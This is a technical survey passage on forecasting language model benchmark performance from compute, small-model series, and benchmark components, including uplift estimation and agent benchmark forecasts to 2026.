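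The formula implies that a model with almost no compute scores zero, which is wrong for a multiple-choice test. For those tests Apple first rescales the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

On a four-option test, for example, a score of 40% becomes 20%. The formula has no term for irreducible error, because the researchers assume that enough compute would give a perfect score. Some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions, so the researchers also offer a version of the formula with a lower ceiling.

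They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. To test the formula, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, including 0.7 on ARC Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HumanEval and GSM8K matter more here than the multiple-choice benchmarks because, like many dangerous-capability evaluations, they require a model to produce something: a working program for HumanEval and a correct number for GSM8K.

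In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average. Two-stage forecasts on the same data missed by 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to accuracy and by 4.7 with an S-curve. The researchers attribute the larger errors to the accuracy curve amplifying errors in the predicted loss. However, the two-stage formulas also fitted the training data slightly less well on average, so amplification may not be the whole explanation.

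The ladder researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy in a single step, their errors were larger on four of eight benchmarks. In the formula they fitted for CommonsenseQA, model size had no effect on accuracy. But their single-step formula had seven free parameters, and they could fit it only to the final results of 16 models. Apple's researchers fitted a formula with two parameters and had runs at 48 compute budgets. The disagreement is probably less about whether to predict the loss first than about how many parameters a small set of runs can support.

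Apple also extrapolated less far, never predicting a run more than 6.7 times larger than the ones it had fitted, while the ladder's shortest extrapolation was to a run about 80 times larger. Apple's comparison therefore doesn't establish which approach would be better for runs 100 or 1,000 times larger.

Apple extended its formula in two ways. One version has separate terms for parameters and data, like the usual law for loss, and missed by 1.8 points on runs kept out of the fit. The other predicts how often a model solves a programming problem at least once in k attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points. In this version, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of k, and falls faster for models trained with more compute. Repeated attempts matter for a cyberattack because an attacker often needs only one to work.

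The direct method still needs small models that can do some of the task. Apple left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task. The researchers also trained a second series on web text alone, without the code and mathematics in their main mixture. Those models scored at chance on programming and mathematics at every size, so their results gave a forecaster no trend to extrapolate.

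### Learning to extrapolate

Every method so far starts from a formula that a person chose. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to continue the accuracy curves of language models. The network learned from 144 openly available training runs, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, giving about 9,500 curves in total.

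The network receives the accuracies measured so far in a training run, the amount of training between them, and the probability that the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens in a held-out text. Ordinary loss averages over such tokens, so a model that is mediocre on all of them can have the same loss as one that is very good on some and very bad on others. The network predicts a range of likely accuracies at any later point in the run.

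In the tests, the researchers gave the network the first 20% of a run, and it predicted the rest. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve that maps loss to accuracy. The S-curve had an advantage because the researchers gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The test runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters, a dataset that was new to the network, and a model that combines the usual architecture with a different one. On 13 tasks that the researchers left out of its training, the network still did better than S-curves fitted to those tasks.

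Small models' scores don't vary much on some benchmarks, so an error of 2 points there is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, always predicting the average accuracy from the training runs would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. On HellaSwag, the network reduced the error much more, from 6.6 points to 0.5. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the network's error was 5.3 points.

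The network also estimates its own uncertainty, which few of the other methods do. Its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. A range is more useful than a single number to a company with a capability threshold, because it gives some idea of how likely the model is to cross that threshold.

About 90% of the improvement over the S-curve came from using the run's own accuracies, and only about 10% from the token probabilities. Most of the improvement therefore depends on information that doesn't exist until the run has started.

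### Why a run already under way is easier to predict

Before a run starts, a forecaster has to estimate how results from smaller models carry over to a larger one. Once the run is under way, the model's size, data and settings are fixed, and the forecaster only has to estimate how much further the model will improve. Any fault or unexpected advantage in the recipe already affects the early scores. A forecast from the first 20% of a run also extrapolates by a factor of only 5, compared with 80 to 600 for the ladder.

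The early part of the run may also include a change that small models can't show. For example, the OLMo 2 models' exam-format scores couldn't be predicted from the ladder of small models, but they were easy to extrapolate once they had jumped.

Even within one training run, forecast error depends on what is measured. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* used a checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B at 80,000 training steps to predict the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The researchers gave the checkpoint solutions written by a stronger model and measured how well it predicted each token, for example how often the next token was among its top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be able to predict the tokens in another model's solution. Forecasts based on these measurements had a typical error of 2.4 points,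 compared with 5.9 for those based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

The new measurements gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the simple curve from compute was almost exactly right. The researchers haven't tested the method on tasks where a model acts as an agent, or shown that the trend holds from one model size to another. The second gap is more serious for forecasting before training, because such a forecast has to extrapolate from small models to a large one.

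A forecast made 20% of the way through a training run can still lead a company to stop, or to prepare safeguards while training continues. But by then the company has used a fifth of the compute and has an early version of the model that somebody could steal.

### Tasks that don't follow the curve

The first objection to these methods is that their success depends on the choice of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, with a clear trend in the average over many tasks. When the 46 tasks were examined separately, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably.

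Their standard was a linear law. If L is the loss on held-out text, a task's score S should follow

S = a·exp(cL) + b

so that plotting S against exp(cL) gives a straight line. The researchers sorted the other 28 tasks by the shape of their plots. On some tasks, models got worse as their loss improved, and on others they got better and then worse. Some scores were very noisy and some showed no trend. In a last group, scores stayed low and then rose steeply, which the researchers call breakthrough scaling. They give no numerical limit for how closely a task had to follow the line, so another reader of the same plots might arrive at a somewhat different percentage.

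The breakthrough tasks don't meet this standard because they follow an S-curve better than a line. The ladder and Meta's forecast both use an S-curve, so the 39% figure understates how many tasks could suit those methods. A steep rise is still hard to predict from data that end before it.

The trend could also depend on which text the researchers used to measure the loss, even though the models and their benchmark scores stayed the same. They compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of web text and other material. On HellaSwag, both groups of models followed the same line when the loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared much better at any given loss when it was measured on a collection of computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better than those trained on C4 when the loss was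 measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on code.

Small differences in how a test is set up had similar effects. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found different trends on three. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down with scale in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The first group used fewer answer options, and the groups also differed in architectures and prompts. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one set of results, apparently because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. MMLU scores improved in both groups' results, but the trends differed in shape and noise.

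These results come from only two projects, and the researchers accept that better techniques may overcome the problem. All three later worked with colleagues on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which was designed partly to handle tasks that follow no standard curve.

Averaging over tasks removes some of the irregularity. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracies on single tasks vary considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models, and cites several studies in which averages were more predictable. The single curve in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also describes mean accuracy over five benchmarks. Averages help a developer predict whether a model will be better in general. They are less useful for dangerous capabilities, because the developer needs to know about a particular ability, and an average could hide an unexpected rise on one test.

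### The effect of wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a further difficulty, because the wrong options weaken the link between compute and accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues traced this to the way testers calculate accuracy. Testers first divide the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options:

p(correct, among the options) = p(correct)/Σ p(option)

They then mark the question right if the correct option has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

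Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model gets the question right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but gets it wrong if a single wrong option has all 0.6. A forecaster who had predicted the 0.4 perfectly still wouldn't know whether the model would answer correctly, because only a probability above 0.5 guarantees a right answer.

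These effects don't necessarily cancel out over thousands of questions, because gains on some may not offset losses on others. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close in probability to the correct answer. The Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for probabilities, correlated with compute better than accuracy did. But it also depends on the wrong options, so it couldn't restore the correlation lost by including them.

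Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that wrong options tend to gain probability along with the correct one as compute increases, so there may be a usable trend. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

The ladder researchers tried a simpler remedy, replacing their task loss with a measure that includes the wrong answers but averages over all questions. When the measure's actual value was known, it predicted accuracy better than task loss did, with a relative error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But forecasts that had to predict the measure first were worse, and the error on MMLU rose from less than 1 point to 9 points for the 7B model and more than 10 for the 13B. The measure barely changes between a weak model and a strong one, so a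 tiny error in predicting it causes a large error in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a difference of less than 0.05 separated random guessing from 83% accuracy.

### Which objections still apply

The newer methods deal with the choice of validation text fairly well. The ladder measures loss on the benchmark's own answers, and Apple's formula doesn't use loss at all, so neither requires choosing between web text and code. The neural network doesn't assume that scores follow a line or an S-curve, but it can recognize only patterns similar to those in the runs it was trained on.

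Wrong answers interfere with prediction less than the correlations on individual questions might suggest. The ladder predicted MMLU to within a point without modelling them. A fixed recipe probably helps, because the probabilities of the wrong options may then change in a similar way from one model to the next, and the fitted S-curve can account for their average effect. This would also explain why a curve from one recipe may fail on another. Tests in which a model writes a program or carries out an attack have no listed options, so they don't have this problem.

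These forecasts still depend on the training recipe staying the same. A company that changes its data or architecture between the small runs and the large one loses much of the basis for its forecast, and companies make such changes because they expect them to improve the model. The forecasts also all leave out whatever post-training adds. None of the methods can forecast performance on a task before models show the first signs of being able to do it. Apple's method needs scores above chance, the ladder needed a special question format, and the neural network needs data from the beginning of the run.

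### The distance from frontier models

The largest model in the ladder study, the 32B, used 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, about one thirty-third of the compute of Llama 3 405B. Apple's largest run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Llama 3 405B's compute. Llama 3 405B dates from 2024, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, though companies seldom publish the figures. Of these forecasts, only Meta's reached a frontier-sized model, and it covered one benchmark, with no stated error.

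A frontier company could afford a better series of small models. The ladder used 3.2% of the compute of the 7B model, and by Denain and Wu's estimates, experiments and other development work already cost some companies several times as much as their final runs. To predict a run of 10^26 FLOP by extrapolating over the same factor of 80, the largest of the small models would need a little over 10^24 FLOP, more than any model the ladder researchers predicted. Such a model might well show the first signs of abilities that are invisible in models of 1 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't pay for a series like that, but one alternative is to pool the results of models that many developers have already trained.

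## Observational scaling laws

Few researchers can afford to train their own series of models, and open model families usually have only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of about 100 existing public models from many developers and looked for relations that hold across all of them.

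Pooling models in this way creates a difficulty, because the same amount of compute produces very different results in different models. Phi-1.5, a small model trained partly on text written by other models, scored 44% on MMLU after about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Llama-2 7B took some 70 times as much compute to reach the same score, so no single curve from compute to accuracy can fit both. Ruan and colleagues instead describe each model by its scores on ordinary benchmarks and use those to predict its scores on harder tasks.

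### Extracting a few components

Their main dataset has scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. These are MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and XWinograd. The last two test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Winogrande in English and XWinograd in several languages.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores are largely redundant. Principal component analysis is a standard way to compress such data. With only two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph with one score on each axis. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's value on it is its position along that direction. The next component is the direction at right angles to the first with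 the most remaining spread. Eight benchmarks give eight components, and a researcher keeps the few that account for most of the spread, or variance.

The first principal component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the eight benchmark scores, and the first three together account for about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. The percentages describe only these eight benchmarks, so the three components may not capture an ability that none of the eight measures.

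### From compute to components to a harder task

The method consists of three equations, given here for scores rather than errors. A model's value on component j is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores B, after subtracting the average score on each benchmark:

P_j = γ_j1·B_1 + γ_j2·B_2 + … + γ_j8·B_8

The weights γ come from the principal component analysis. Within a family f, such as the three sizes of Llama-2, each component should follow a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

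P_j = θ_fj·log C + ν_fj

The slope θ and the starting point ν belong to that family. For the first component, this line explains more than 90% of the variation within each family that Ruan and colleagues examined. The other two components follow compute less closely. Finally, a logistic curve gives the score Y on the harder task:

Y = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_1·P_1 + β_2·P_2 + β_3·P_3 + α)))

The numbers β and α depend on the task but are the same for every family, which is why a single curve can use all the models. (The full version has one more parameter, for tasks with a minimum score above zero, but most of the fits didn't need it.)

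To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert the sum inside the curve into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need for the same result. For a task in which the model unscrambles the letters of a word, they obtained

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = 2.00·log10(C*) − 6.11

with C* the Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. The curve gives about 9% at the compute of Llama-2 7B and 44% at that of Llama-2 70B.

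### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues checked the method with backtests, fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. Their usual cut-off was the training compute of Llama-2 7B, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which left 47 models for the fit and 30 for the test. The test model with the most training compute, Llama-3 70B, used 75 times the cut-off.

One group of tests used tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The four main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. A steep S-curve looks like a jump when only five models cover a huge range of compute, but dozens of models fill in the slope. On the arithmetic tasks, too many models below the usual compute cut-off already had near-perfect scores,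 so the researchers lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the inputs. They report accurate predictions on all four tasks, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. When they tested transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast matched the general rise but not its exact course.

Error here is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. When the cut-off on the emergent tasks was varied, predictions from the three components had much lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons.

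Like forecasts from series of small models, this method needs the weaker models to show some success. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) argues that a group of methods, including this one, assume the score has already begun to improve smoothly. Ruan and colleagues' choices are consistent with this criticism. For a newer and harder set of benchmarks, they left out two on which existing open models showed no real ability, and raised the cut-off to include more capable models in the fit.

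Agent benchmarks, in which a model takes many actions in a row, are closer to the evaluations that matter for safety. Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard results for post-trained models, including commercial ones whose training compute is secret. They held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark and predicted their scores from the rest. The forecasts for both were accurate and gave programming skill a large weight, but they were tested only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench and on GPT-4 for AgentBoard. With 20% of the AgentBench models held out instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

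They also predicted the effect of two elicitation techniques, which they call post-training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency combines the answers from several such attempts, five in this study. On the published curves for GSM8K, chain-of-thought raises the score from about 6% to 17% at Llama-2 7B's level of compute, and from 17% to 61% at Llama-2 70B's. A developer who tried the technique only on small models could easily have dismissed it, but a curve fitted to weak models predicted the larger gain. The study didn't cover fine-tuning or heavier use of run-time compute.

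In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to check them on later models. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute of the usual cut-off. The formulas predicted scores on the emergent tasks accurately and were a little off for GSM8K without chain-of-thought. This is better evidence than a backtest, but it didn't forecast Llama 3 405B's abilities in advance, because the researchers needed the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks before they could predict the others.

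Kearns (2026) independently tested the components in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using a public leaderboard with results for 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns predicted results on each task using components extracted from the other 18. The average squared error on the test data was 1.473, compared with 3.561 for a forecast from model size alone. The errors are not in percentage points, so only the comparison is informative. The components did better than size on all 19 tasks. A model that Kearns designed reduced the average error to 1.156, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

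Kearns objects that the first component is largely a proxy for model size, which would make it a poor measure of a distinct capability. That would help a forecaster, since a company knows the size of its next model in advance. But in a typical run of the experiment, size explained only about half of the variation in that component.

### A model trained for one domain

Ruan and colleagues assume that model families share the same few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. A model with extra training in one domain is a good test of this assumption. For example, Code Llama is Llama-2 trained further, mostly on computer code, and the published dataset contains both.

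| Model | Compute (10^21 FLOP) | MMLU | HumanEval | XWinograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 | 44% | 34% | 51% |
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 44% | 13% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 106 | 31% | 34% | 73% |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 70% | 30% | 82% |
| Code Llama 70B | 1,268 | 60% | 55% | 78% |

A model family's efficiency varies by task, so a single number can't describe it. Code Llama's extra training made it much better than Llama-2 at programming and worse at exam questions. Code Llama 7B beat Llama-2 70B on HumanEval with an eighth of the compute. A straight line between the two Llama-2 models would put Code Llama 7B at about 15% on HumanEval and 46% on MMLU, but it scored 34% and 31%. Phi-1.5 is just as uneven. It equals Llama-2 7B on MMLU with a small fraction of the compute but is close to guessing on XWinograd.

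The equations are less restrictive than the slogan because they allow each model family its own slope and starting point on each component. They can therefore represent Code Llama as strong at programming but weaker in general. The method can account for this specialization once someone has measured Code Llama's benchmark scores.

The riskier assumption is that β and α are the same for every family. It implies that two models with the same eight scores will do equally well on any harder task. A company could train a model on thousands of hacking exercises without much effect on its scores for school science or pronouns, so the forecast of its hacking score would hardly change. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the error on the phonetic alphabet has a similar cause, since their benchmarks may not cover that skill well.

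The fitted weights also reflect correlations among past models rather than what a task requires. XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, has by far the largest weight in the formula for three-digit subtraction. If the predicted subtraction score is 50%, one more point on XWinograd raises it to 58%. Training a model on pronouns is unlikely to improve its arithmetic, so a new training recipe could easily break this relation.

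### What a company would still have to predict

Before a training run, the planned model has no benchmark scores, so it has no components to put into the logistic curve. The company would first have to train small models with the new recipe, measure their components, fit the straight line for that family and extend it to the planned compute. It could then use the curve to predict performance on a harder task. This is a two-stage forecast with components in place of loss, and nearly all of Ruan and colleagues' evidence concerns the second stage.

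*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* was revised in July 2024 to clarify that its predictions rest on benchmark scores instead of training compute. The paper also lists as a limitation that its method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier work that summarizes models by a few underlying capabilities, noting that some of these methods are not meant to extrapolate to future models.

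The two stages can compound each other's errors. On the word-unscrambling curve, a company that overestimated its Llama-2-equivalent compute by a factor of three would predict 72% for a model that should score 50%. For three-digit subtraction, whose curve is steeper, it would predict 93%. Subtraction also depends heavily on the third component:

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = 5.98·P_1 + 8.74·P_2 + 39.55·P_3 − 4.68

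An error of 0.05 in P_3, the third component, would change a forecast of 50% to 12% or 88%. A company would have trouble predicting P_3 accurately from small runs because it is one of the components that follow compute less closely.

Ruan and colleagues tried a few forecasts from compute within a single model family. They found that these forecasts usually need at least five models and depend heavily on the setting. For each of the two families they show, Qwen1.5 and OPT, the extrapolation was accurate on one task but not on another.

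The method is more useful once pretraining has finished. A company could then run cheap benchmarks on the new model and use the scores to estimate the result of an expensive evaluation before carrying it out. It would first need results from that evaluation for other models, but not very many. Ruan and colleagues used models' components to choose sets that would minimize the expected error in the fitted curve, and found that 12 models chosen this way gave nearly the same results as all 47. Randomly chosen sets did much worse. Testing a dozen models is affordable if the test is automated, but not if it requires trials with human novices.

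### The best score that a compute budget can buy

Zhang and colleagues return to compute as the input, which a company does know before a run. Their boundary near the top of the range of scores, unlike an average, also gets around the differences between families. For each benchmark, it has the form

q(C) = y_0 + A/(1 + exp(−(a + b·log10 C)))

where y_0 is the lowest score, A is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. C is the pretraining compute. To keep 98% of models below the curve, the fitting procedure penalizes a score above it about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below.

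Zhang and colleagues avoided fitting the very best scores because some of those are suspect. Benchmaxx, a model with a billion parameters, scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, when the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, but a real improvement in method usually raises the scores of several models.

Their backtest used thousands of open models and covered releases from mid-2024 to March 2025.

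| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Rose at first |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Kept rising |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

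In the published tests, the proportion of new models below the boundary differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the six benchmarks. This is only modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The measure counts how many models exceed the boundary but ignores how far they exceed it, so it gives little evidence about the error in a forecast for one particular model.

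Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still held for most tasks. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the best scores had risen mostly among models trained with a lot of compute. They also estimated boundaries by model size. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% in the earliest data to 94% in the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this change may come from training small models on more data, which uses more compute without increasing model size. Even so, treating the early mathematics boundary as a ceiling would have led to badly underestimating later models.

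Post-training seems to explain part of the difference between tasks. Base models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following, so better post-training has more room to raise scores in those two areas. A dangerous capability that depends on such skills might shift in the same way. An old boundary would then be least reliable for the abilities that developers are working hardest to improve.

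Compute also predicted some scores at the frontier poorly. Among leading models with known compute, the boundary rose clearly with compute on the hardest part of GPQA but did not rise on two mathematics tests. Zhang and colleagues also extracted principal components from their open-model data and found that only the first clearly rose with compute. If the same is true of a company's own models, the company could forecast their general capability from compute, but not the smaller components on which a particular task may depend.

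### Training on the test task

A newer model may score higher on a benchmark because its developer prepared it for that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating. The developer uses knowledge of the evaluation to choose training data, for example by including many multiple-choice questions, but doesn't train on the test questions.

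On MMLU, newer models appear to make better use of compute than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same task-relevant data before testing them, to remove the effect of differences in preparation for the test. Old and new models then followed the same scaling law, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. Most of the apparent emergence also disappeared, including cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain.

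If a developer trains a model for particular tests, the effect on an observational scaling law's prediction depends on which tests they are. If the model was trained for the ordinary benchmarks, the capability components estimated from them will be too high, and the method will overestimate its score on a harder task. If it was trained for the harder task instead, the method will underestimate that score. A company that uses reinforcement learning to improve its model at programming and computer administration may unintentionally be preparing it for a hacking evaluation.

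Zhang and colleagues looked for one form of this problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. If scores Y on two tests both follow S-curves in compute, plotting ln(Y/(1 − Y)) for one test against the other should give a straight line. Models released after the competition would lie above the line if developers had trained on its questions. Among 90 models with comparable scores on an older mathematics test, the later ones lay slightly above the line, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Every model's score on the older test could also be affected, so this result can't rule out that developers prepared models for competition mathematics in general.

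The benchmarks used as inputs can also become outdated. Six of the eight that Ruan and colleagues used come from the first version of a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues found that in the leaderboard's later period, more compute brought little or no gain on any of its six tests except MMLU. They suspect that the tests had become too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Components based on these tests would no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, so a forecaster would have to rebuild the components from newer tests and fit the curves again.

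Fine-tuning every model on the same data before testing would reduce the confound. For dangerous capabilities, this would also serve as elicitation, but a company would have to fine-tune every model in the fit as well as the new one.

### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmark scores

All of these methods predict what a model can do alone. For misuse, a company also needs to know how much the model helps a person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the ratio

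U = (performance of people with the model)/(performance of people without it)

The people without the model still have ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't help, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles performance. Measuring the ratio takes an experiment with human participants, which can last months. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to predict it from public benchmark scores BM_1 to BM_n with a linear regression:

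U ≈ β_1·BM_1 + β_2·BM_2 + … + β_n·BM_n

Researchers would fit the benchmark weights to past uplift studies, using different benchmarks for each danger. They might use graduate-level biology exams and an instruction-following test for biological weapons, and HumanEval and exploit-writing exercises for cyberattacks. A developer would then estimate the uplift of each minor new version from its benchmark scores, and repeat the uplift study with human participants only as a spot check or when the estimate passed a set limit.

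Nobody has yet shown that this works. Vaccaro and colleagues offer it as an initial step and report no fitted weights or predictions. Their review of public studies suggests why a fit would be difficult. Only five of the nine experiments it lists come with uplift ratios, and those five used different tasks and scoring methods. The largest set of ratios for one task has four values, from two Anthropic studies in which participants drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the study in that model's system card found an uplift of 2.1, while the later study found 1.5. With so few values and so much variation between studies, a regression on several benchmarks could fit the existing results perfectly and still fail to predict new ones.

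Even a well-tested version would need the new model's benchmark scores, so before a training run the company would have to forecast those too. The formula also fails in the most serious case, when nobody can do the task without the model but some people can with its help, because the ratio is then infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues say this result calls for the highest level of scrutiny, but a linear regression can't be fitted to an infinite value or predict one.

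## Forecasts of agent benchmarks made in February 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published forecasts of how well the best AI models would do in January 2026 on three tests, including one of hacking and one of AI research. Anyone can now work out the errors, because the forecasts were public almost a year ahead. OpenAI had kept its earlier GPT-4 forecasts private until the results were in.

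The forecasts concern agents, which are models connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets them run commands, see what happens and try again. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent is given 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Cybench has 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. RE-Bench, built by the evaluation group METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip. A RE-Bench score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching the result of human experts, so an agent that does better than the experts scores above 1.

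### Six methods

The researchers compared six methods. Each starts from either a model's pretraining compute or its release date, and some take an intermediate step. The release date is a proxy for both compute and algorithmic progress, because developers have increased their compute and improved their algorithms year after year.

A one-step method fits an S-curve directly from the input x to the score y:

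y = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

The fit uses only models on the frontier, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had outscored, because the aim is to predict the best available model's score rather than the average model's.

A two-step method is a two-stage forecast through a measure of general capability, z, with a straight line fitted to the frontier models and then an S-curve:

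z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f)

One choice for z is the first principal component of benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues had used. The other is the Elo rating that the website Chatbot Arena calculates from people's votes on which of two models' answers is better. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Each of the two inputs can be used directly or through either of the two intermediate measures, which gives six methods.

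Substituting the line into the S-curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also an S-curve in x. The two-step method therefore predicts the same kind of curve as the one-step method and differs only in how it estimates the parameters. It can fit the second equation to all models instead of only the few on the frontier. This assumes that weak and strong models share the same relation between capability and score.

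### Choosing a method by backtest

To choose among the six, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest on 38 open models and the same six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next. Then they added that group to the fit, predicted the following one, and repeated this for the last. The typical errors (root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) for frontier models were, in percentage points:

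| Intermediate step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method used release date to predict the principal component, then used the component to predict agent benchmark scores. The researchers instead chose the second most accurate method, which replaced the component with the Chatbot Arena rating, because almost all frontier models have a release date and a rating. Many lack some of the benchmark scores needed for the component, and developers no longer disclose training compute for most of them.

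The backtest is weak evidence about the accuracy of an eleven-month forecast, because few of the 38 models were on the frontier, some test periods lasted only two months, and the benchmarks were question sets instead of agent tasks.

Compute had predicted scores better in an older backtest. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted S-curves to results from models of 36 sizes and 11 architectures, holding out the models trained with the most compute. When extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the curves missed aggregate scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by 6 points on average. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half of the predictions were within 10%, but a minority missed by much more, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Averaging probably reduces the error less for 40 hacking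 challenges, because one new skill may improve many scores together.

### The forecasts

Because scores depend heavily on elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues made a low-elicitation and a high-elicitation forecast for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For the low-elicitation forecasts, they tested 17 models with one simple scaffold that offered two command shells and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecasts, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams had designed elaborate scaffolds for a particular test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

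| Test | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 90% in January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 90% in June 2027 | – |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
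| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

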